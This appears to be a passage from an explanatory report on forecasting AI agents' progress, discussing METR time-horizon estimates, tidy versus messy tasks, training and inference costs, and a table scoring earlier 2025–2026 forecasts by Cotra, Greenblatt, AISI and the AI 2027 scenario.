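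Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work into pieces that don't require this understanding might take two months. The argument also depends heavily on agents succeeding "consistently". Six months of full-time work contains about 13 tasks of 80 hours. If agents got each task right 80% of the time and nobody caught the failures, they would complete the project only about 5% of the time. Good checking would raise that rate a lot, but checking is hardest on the parts that need judgement.

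### Why they might persist on messy work

Naam thinks tests are misleading because a program has to be able to mark them, which favours clear-cut tasks. He also argues the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. In 2025, Marcus similarly criticised people for using METR's chart to predict how AI would do on much messier work.

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors should apply to tidy tasks too, so the progress on long tidy tasks is evidence against it. That progress isn't evidence against Naam's and Marcus's position, which is compatible with an agent that breaks into a simulated network every time but still can't be trusted with a family's bills.

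### Does practice on tests teach judgement?

Much of the disagreement is about whether training on verifiable tasks also improves models' work on tasks that no program can grade. It could do so directly, because habits such as checking assumptions and noticing contradictions are useful in almost any task. It could also do so indirectly, if agents that code well help researchers find better ways to train judgement.

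Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. METR's researchers rated the best new models higher at designing evaluations than models from a year ago, and OpenAI's researchers gave Codex some credit for the ideas behind their newest model.

Other results show little improvement. The best feasibility score in Anthropic's weapons-planning exercises didn't rise with its newest model, and reliability on GAIA's open-ended tasks hardly changed in two years.

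Across these comparisons, judgement seems to be improving more slowly than verifiable skills. But none of them varied only the amount of training on verifiable tasks, and companies may also have trained their models on judgement directly. A better experiment would take two copies of a model, give one extra training in coding and mathematics, and have experts blindly compare research proposals from both.

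### What if long tasks cost too much?

A model might be able to do a long task, but only at a price few people would pay. Some costs are falling quickly. The median attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

Reliability can take a lot of tokens, though, as it did with the LEAD method. That may be worthwhile for a proof or a security test, where one success is very valuable. It is harder to justify for routine office work, especially if a person still has to check the result.

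Training costs could slow progress as well. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. If it takes up half the budget, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A developer can therefore increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small share of the budget, but not for long. After that, the developer needs much bigger budgets or more efficient methods. METR's assessment suggests that this won't stop Anthropic's progress in the next year, but it provides little evidence about later years.

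### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

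Less than two months later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra decided her forecast had been much too low and guessed the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about one working week, is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks. A newer model could also still reach 100 hours.

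The forecasts below cover a mix of tidy and messy work. thezvi reports a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Naam describes the scenario *AI 2027*, which the leaders of the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025 and have since updated.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | Too low: about 40 hours by November |
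| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Too high so far |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times | Probably too low: METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI |
| AISI, on Zero Energy | No model released in 2026 will succeed | Too low: two succeeded |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Agents do software tasks that take people months by late 2026 | Too high: about a week |
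| Social-media claim, 2025 | A reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks over an hour within 12 months | Too high |
| Expert panel, laboratory trial | 27% of novices with models complete the core tasks | Too high: 5.2% |

Marcus was right to dismiss the social-media claim. Nearly a year after the claim, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most two-to-four-hour tasks without help, though what counts as a "reasonable job" is debatable.

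These forecasts tended to be too low for tidy tasks and too high for messy ones. But there are only seven, and two are exceptions. Cotra's March guess and *AI 2027* were both about software tasks, and both have been too high so far.

How accurate *AI 2027* looks also depends on the measure. thezvi thinks AI's speedup of research is several months ahead of that scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks agents can complete by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because an assistant that often fails at a three-hour job can still save a researcher a lot of time.
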